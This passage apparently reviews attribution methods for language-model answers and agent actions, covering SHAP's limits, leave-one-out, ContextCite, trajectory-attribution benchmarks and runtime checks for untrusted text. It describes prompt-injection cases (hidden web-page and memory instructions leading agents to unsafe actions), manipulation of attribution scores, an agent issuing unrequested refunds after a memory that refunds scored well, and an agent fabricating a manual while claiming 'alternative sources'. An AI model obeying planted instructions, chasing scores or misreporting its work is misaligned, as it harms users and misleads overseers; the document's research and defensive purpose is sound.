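The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are, to combine any behavior inside that range with simple behavior outside it.

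A model with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, gives an applicant a 0.7 chance of a loan, and has an average prediction of 0.5 over the baseline. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so income gets a score of 0.2. But the predicted chance could be rising or falling with income near this applicant's salary, because predictions at other incomes can vary to keep the average at 0.5. The score therefore doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant.

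Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviors a user wants to tell apart, some pair of models shows one each and gets identical scores. Any test based on the score alone then satisfies

share of true negatives it gets right ≤ 1 − share of true positives it gets right,

where each share is the worst case over all the models in question. A coin flip does equally well. This doesn't rule out that the scores are informative about the models people actually train, so the researchers also tested small networks on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

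The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that meet its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to removing passages, because its proof needs a feature that varies continuously and a passage is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say it could be extended to features with "more than a few distinct values", but presence has only two. Leave-one-out also falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete, meaning its scores don't always add up to the total effect. In the airline example they add up to 0 or 1.80 instead of 0.90. ContextCite's scores don't have to add up to the total effect either.

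Shapley values for passages are complete and linear, and they have a similar weakness even when each passage can only be present or deleted. The help page scored 0.45 whether deleting it would leave the probability at 0.95 or cut it to 0.05. The problem the theorem describes also arises when a passage is edited instead of deleted. The help page's score doesn't predict what the agent would say if the page gave a deadline of 48 hours.

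### When someone wants the scores to mislead

Someone who controls part of the context can influence the attribution scores as well as the answer. Leave-one-out misses planted text when it is redundant, as it did in the TracLLM tests with several copies of one instruction. Sengupta and colleagues warn that some methods may instead give repeated malicious text so much credit that it looks legitimate. Asking the model for citations is no safer, because Wang and colleagues found in the same tests that planted instructions can make it cite the wrong texts. Krishna and colleagues mention earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair.

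Wang and colleagues also argue that TracLLM is hard to evade, because any text that changes the output must have influenced it, and the method measures influence. Their proof depends on assumptions about how the texts combine. Subtle attacks may be harder to trace than blatant ones. In one ContextCite test, a planted instruction only added a false mention of 10-ball pool to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, and the instruction ranked in the top three sources but not first.

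### Good enough for a stated question

The best reply is that people rarely need to know which source mattered in general. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. This can take many runs when a feature has many possible values. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. For a passage that is either present or absent, a few runs may be enough.

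| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Would the answer change without this document? | Delete it and run the model again |
| Could this document have produced the answer by itself? | Run the model with only this document |
| Does the answer depend on this fact, wherever it appears? | Delete every copy together |
| How should several publishers share a payment? | Agree on a rule, such as the Shapley value |
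| Which of two copies did the model read? | Deletion can't settle this |

The third test requires finding the copies, which Yuan and colleagues partly automated. A model states the fact in a passage, a program searches the document for possible repeats, and the model checks each one. Covering all the confirmed copies cut the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. Covering every copy the researchers knew of cut it to 20–24%. Covering the same amount of unrelated text made little difference, so the drop didn't come simply from removing more of the page.

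A rough ranking can also be enough if a person checks the result. In one of the prompt injection tests, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's suicide instead of the planted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure to find the attack, but the model also refused without the planted text, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

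If an airline's manual and help page both give the same wrong deadline, the airline needs to find and correct both, because its agent will keep giving that deadline until it does. The airline doesn't need to know which one the model read or how much each contributed to the answer.

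## Can an agent's action be traced to the step that led to it?

Besides documents, the airline agent's context includes its own earlier messages, reasoning and tool calls, each of which depended on what came before. Tracing the cancellation requires separating the steps that led to it from those that merely preceded it.

### Why actions are harder to trace than sentences

Agents' histories are long, and most of their content is irrelevant to any one action. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the airline example, collected 1,141 questions about actions by agents running GPT-4.1. The median action had 23 steps before it, 19 of which had nothing to do with the answer. The step that mattered was typically five steps before the action.

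An action also combines several decisions. The cancellation, for example, involved choosing to cancel and choosing a reservation number. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that an explanation must also cover why the agent took the action at that moment, given what it knew and the other tools it could have used. They applied SHAP and LIME to agent runs and found that these methods could identify broad habits, such as poor error recovery, that were associated with failure across many runs, but could not reliably show which rule an agent had broken in a particular run. A language model that checked each log against a list of rules did this better.

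The hardest problem is that later steps depend on earlier ones. A search result may lead an agent to choose a tool, whose output then leads to the action. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) therefore separates a step's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when that step is changed but every later step stays the same. The total effect also includes the step's influence through later steps. A step like the search result can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

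Mahale works through an artificial run with four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Step 2 is a retrieval, and step 4 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect, and the outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run to be explained, steps 2 and 4 both produced a 1, so the outcome was 1.

Mahale measures a step's effect by redrawing the step's result at random and rerunning the later steps. Mahale doesn't delete the step, because an agent with a step missing is in a situation it would never normally meet. If the later steps use fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 lowers the expected outcome by 0.5, as much as redrawing the retrieval does, even though step 1 has no effect on anything. This happens because rerunning the later steps gives the retrieval another chance to produce a 0. If the later steps instead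 reuse the random draws from the original run, step 1 correctly scores 0. The retrieval scores −0.5, half of it direct and half through the tool call.

Reusing the random draws can still give a misleading score. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's result, so the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel. The retrieval's score is then exactly 0, even though it affected the outcome.

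Even with perfect measurements, the answer depends on what counts as the cause. One rule identifies the last step that still made a measurable difference, and another identifies the step with the largest total effect. On 60 simulated runs, the first rule gave the tool call every time, while the second gave the retrieval 52 times. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the outcome originated in the retrieval but became final at the tool call. A company explaining an agent's decision would therefore have to say which of the two points it had identified. These results come from a toy example, and Mahale has designed but not yet run an experiment on a real system.

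### Finding the step that made a run fail

Much of the research asks a narrower question, which is where a failed run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the mistake at step *t* is decisive when

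*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

The steps after *t* can change in response to the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Language models that read the logs named the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the exact step in at most 14.2%. In one of the procedures tested, the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first serious mistake. *DeFA* (2026) reports that, with other models, this procedure finds the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model, and comes within three steps of it in about 60%. Coming within three steps may be enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway.

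*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested 13 models on runs that ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step 41.1% of the time. When the mistake was in tool use, five commercial models averaged 11.6%. Longer runs were harder, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs with up to five steps to 23.9% on runs with 11 or more. The benchmark is deliberately difficult because it excludes every run on which four language models agreed about the fault.

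People also find this hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling Who&When, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They had to judge from the log whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120. The programming runs also involve different work, so length may not explain the whole drop.

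Failure attribution is a search for the step that made a run fail, so it finds nothing when the run succeeds. For example, it would find no faulty step in the run where the customer-service agent issued an unrequested refund.

### Revealing the history one step at a time

Qian and colleagues designed a method for such cases that works on any action, good or bad. It first divides the agent's history into components *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Each component is one message, thought, tool result or retrieved memory. The program shows the model the first component, then the first two, then the first three, and each time records the log-probability of the action *a* that the agent eventually took:

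ψᵢ = log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ).

A component's score is the rise in this number when the component appears:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

The table applies this to the refund, with invented probabilities.

| Newly revealed component | Probability of the refund | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks about a delayed shipment | 0.02 | −3.91 | |
| Shipping tool confirms the delay | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
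| Memory that past refunds scored well | 0.60 | −0.51 | 2.71 |
| Agent's thought that a refund would help | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.29 |

The memory has by far the largest gain, so the method would send the developer there.

A memory can contain many sentences, so the next stage scores the sentences inside each high-scoring component. For a sentence *s* in component *i*, the program calculates two numbers. The first is a leave-one-out score, which measures whether the sentence was necessary:

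Drop(*s*) = log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ) − log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ without *s*).

The other measures whether the sentence is sufficient, by showing the model nothing else:

Hold(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ).

The sentence's score is the sum of Drop and Hold. Suppose the memory includes the sentence "Refunds received high scores." If deleting it lowers the probability of a refund from 0.60 to 0.05, Drop is log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.48. If the probability is 0.30 with that sentence alone, Hold is log(0.30/0.60), or about −0.69, and the score is 1.79.

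When the two formulas are added, the probability given the full history cancels out. What remains is

Drop(*s*) + Hold(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ without *s*),

which here is log(0.30/0.05). The score therefore compares what the sentence can do without the rest of the history with what the rest can do without the sentence. A sentence that matters only in combination with others can score badly, because it does little by itself.

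The first stage has its own bias because it reveals components in the order they occurred. If two components contain the same information, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit, but if the action needs two components together, the later one gets nearly all the credit.

Attribution can also rank the agent's own words above the input that prompted them. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a user told a fitness-coaching agent that squats had injured their knee, and the agent switched to a gentler plan. When the user later asked to train legs again, the agent recommended low-impact exercises. The method ranked the agent's earlier reply, not the user's report of the injury, as the main influence. This may be accurate, since the reply spelled out the new plan, but a developer looking for the origin of the advice would have to go back one more step.

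### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven of the cases themselves and took the eighth from an existing benchmark. Four show normal behavior, and the other four show a problem that causes no explicit error. The refund example is not one of the eight.

In one case, a family's financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier statement that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an agent had to find a report and write a training manual from it. It never found the report, but wrote the manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The user's request, which described the report's main findings, had the highest score. This suggests that the agent made up the manual from that description.

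However, the request also ranked first in a run where the agent correctly answered questions about an attached memo, but in that run the memo scored high too. To spot the invented manual, a reviewer would have to notice that no tool result had much influence, which isn't obvious from a list of the top-scoring components.

To test the sentence scores, five people independently marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time with Drop and Hold, and 81.25% with either leave-one-out or ContextCite. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the advantage could come down to two cases. The test also covered only sentences within components that the first stage had already selected. The evidence that the first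 stage selects the right components comes from the case studies.

### A larger test with 1,351 runs

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their 1,351 runs come from three sets of agent tasks: AgentDojo, Agent3Sigma Stage and Agent3Sigma Canary. The runs include ordinary actions that served the user's request, unsafe actions and refusals. In each run, one earlier component is labelled as the primary cause. For example, when an agent disclosed someone's banking records, the labelled cause was an instruction stored in its memory.

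Chen et al. compared the first stage of Qian et al.'s method with leave-one-out, applied to whole components. The table shows how often each method ranked the labeled cause first.

| Behavior | Runs scored | Revealing steps in order | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions (AgentDojo) | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe actions, AgentDojo | 231 | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe actions, Stage | 186 | 31.2% | 59.7% |
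| Unsafe actions, Canary | 114 | 36.8% | 32.5% |
| All unsafe actions | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusals | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |

The paper's text says that ordinary actions are easier to attribute than the other two kinds under both methods, but its figures support this only for the method that reveals steps in order. With leave-one-out, ordinary actions are the hardest of the three to attribute.

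Easy cases also inflate the scores for ordinary actions. In 117 of those runs, the agent acted immediately after the user's request, so the only other candidate was the system instructions. Both methods got all 117 right. On the remaining 292, revealing steps scored 46.9% and leave-one-out scored 12.0%. These runs average at most about eight components, so picking one at random would do about as well as leave-one-out.

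Leave-one-out probably does so badly here because the history is redundant. Once an agent has made several tool calls for a task, the user's goal can be inferred from those calls, so deleting the original request changes little. Revealing the history in order avoids this problem because the request is credited before later steps repeat its information. For an unsafe action, the labeled cause often comes late, as when an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction. Nothing before that instruction would have led to the action, so deleting it can have a large effect.

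Leave-one-out was also less accurate when other components came between an unsafe action and its labeled cause. It ranked the cause first 36.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 85.2% when the cause came immediately before the action.

Some unsafe actions also have a labeled chain of contributing steps. An attack chain contains the steps that passed a harmful influence along, and an execution chain contains the steps that carried it out. In AgentDojo, the three components that leave-one-out ranked highest included an average of 80% of the steps in the execution chains but only 23% of those in the attack chains. A security team would probably care more about the attack chains, though only 30 AgentDojo runs had one.

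A developer who doesn't know in advance whether an action was ordinary or unsafe can't use these results to choose between the methods. The developer can run both, but then someone has to decide what to do when the methods give different answers.

### Asking about one part of an action

Both methods explain the action as a whole. Liu and colleagues instead have the auditor ask a specific question. Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 questions of four kinds:

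- Which policy clause governed the action?
- Which step first supplied a particular value in the tool call?
- How did an earlier failure lead to the action?
- What led to an unsafe action?

The method never queries the model that acted, so it works on logs from a closed model. It gives the log to a small open model and asks which of two actions the agent should take next. One is the action the agent took, and the other leaves out whatever is being traced. To find where a reservation number came from, for example, the alternative is to act without committing to that number.

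The small model's preference for the real action is the difference between the logits of the two options. The program averages this difference over both orders of the options, so that the labels "A" and "B" don't affect the result. It then measures how sensitive the average, *J*, is to each token *i* of the log, and gives more weight to tokens similar in meaning to the question:

w(*i*) = ‖∂*J*/∂*e*ᵢ‖₁ × exp(*R*ᵢ / *c*).

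Here *e*ᵢ is the token's numerical form, *R*ᵢ is its similarity to the question, and the constant *c* controls how much that similarity counts. A step's score is the sum over its tokens, divided by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps don't score highest just because of their length. Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the log is.

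Three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters score each log separately. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. This happened for 38% of the questions, and the answer was right 77% of the time. When they disagree, a slightly larger model chooses among the steps that any of them ranked in its top three.

On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, this system found the labeled source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole log and answered directly, scored 60.4%, the highest of the frontier models compared. GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6%. The comparison leaves out newer models, which might do better. Scores also differed widely between the four kinds of question.

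| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Cause of an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Sonnet often cited a general statement of the agent's permissions instead of the specific clause that applied. The small models were bad at finding where a value came from, and in 73% of their errors on this task they picked a later step that repeated the value. In one run, an agent looked up a customer's old order and found the ZIP code 77242. It used the code to correct another order, then to update the customer's account. The system traced the code in the account update to the corrected order instead of the old one. If the code had been wrong, an engineer following that answer would have missed the record that introduced it.

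Liu and colleagues also tried revealing steps in order, as Qian and colleagues do, with the same three small models. This approach ranked the labeled source first for 25.9% of the questions with one model, 6.5% with another and 0.1% with the third. This is not a fair test of Qian and colleagues' method, because Liu and colleagues' version couldn't take the question into account, and Qian and colleagues used the model that produced the actions, which is about 25 to 35 times as large as the small models. But the results suggest the method doesn't transfer well to small stand-in models.

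### What the labels measure

All these percentages measure agreement with labels, and the labels are judgments about what the log shows. In A3Bench, GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to help with theirs, and they acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. Neither labeling procedure involved rerunning the agent without the labeled step to see whether it still acted the same way. Liu and colleagues say their labels do not establish causes inside the model.

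Leave-one-out measures what happens when a step is missing, at least for the model that does the scoring, so when it disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong about the cause. If an agent would have sent an email even with the user's request deleted, because its earlier tool calls made the task clear, then the action no longer depended on the request's text, but a person would still call the request the reason for the email. The 12% score on ordinary actions may therefore partly reflect a difference in what "cause" means rather than a failure of the method.

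For 255 A3Bench questions about runs by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, Liu and colleagues could compare attribution using Qwen itself with attribution using other models. Two Granite models were much worse than Qwen at reproducing its actions but better at finding the labeled sources. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using stand-in models. It also suggests that the benchmark tests how well a method can follow a log, because if the labels identified what caused Qwen's actions, using Qwen's own gradients should have been an advantage.

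Reviewers also flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because a step other than the labeled one could plausibly count as the source. Without the flagged questions, the small-model system still led Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 70.4% to 67.9%. But when the four kinds of question were weighted equally, Sonnet led on the remaining questions, by 66.4% to 65.0%. Which system is better for an auditor therefore depends on which kinds of question they ask most.

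Researchers can get labels that don't rest on opinion by causing the failure deliberately. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to cause an error, then lets the run continue, so the faulty step is known for certain. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

But a system may get a near-perfect score without being able to trace errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately and never compared two steps. In one set of Who&When Pro runs, from an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. In another set, the classifier found the step 95.2% of the time from the agent's written reasoning. Planting an error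 evidently changes the step's wording enough for the classifier to detect it.

The text-game runs contained an even simpler clue, because the agent's reasoning stopped after the planted error. Always choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without that training fell by at most 9 points.

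Scores on planted errors can be misleading, as results on a third benchmark, AFTraj, show. A word-based classifier that saw only the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural errors, which agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two had the same overall score because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. The planted errors were also mostly in different subjects from the natural ones, which may explain part of the gap between planted and natural scores. A developer debugging a real agent faces only natural errors, so the score on those is the relevant one.

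### Checking for untrusted text

Some security tools use similar influence scores while an agent is running. Before a tool call runs, they estimate whether it follows from the user's request or from text the agent read elsewhere, such as a web page or an email. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, separates tool calls that the user's intent supports from those that depend on outside text more than the request warrants, which may result from instructions hidden in that text.

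Here the tool needs to know what caused the call, so a label based on a plausible reading of the log is not enough. But the cause doesn't settle whether the call is allowed. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so outside text must influence the transfer even though the user authorized it. In 24 matched cases, moving a necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result always gave the action a more attack-like score. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user had not authorized. A tool that measures influence without checking who the user meant to pay will therefore either block some legitimate transfers or let some attacks through.
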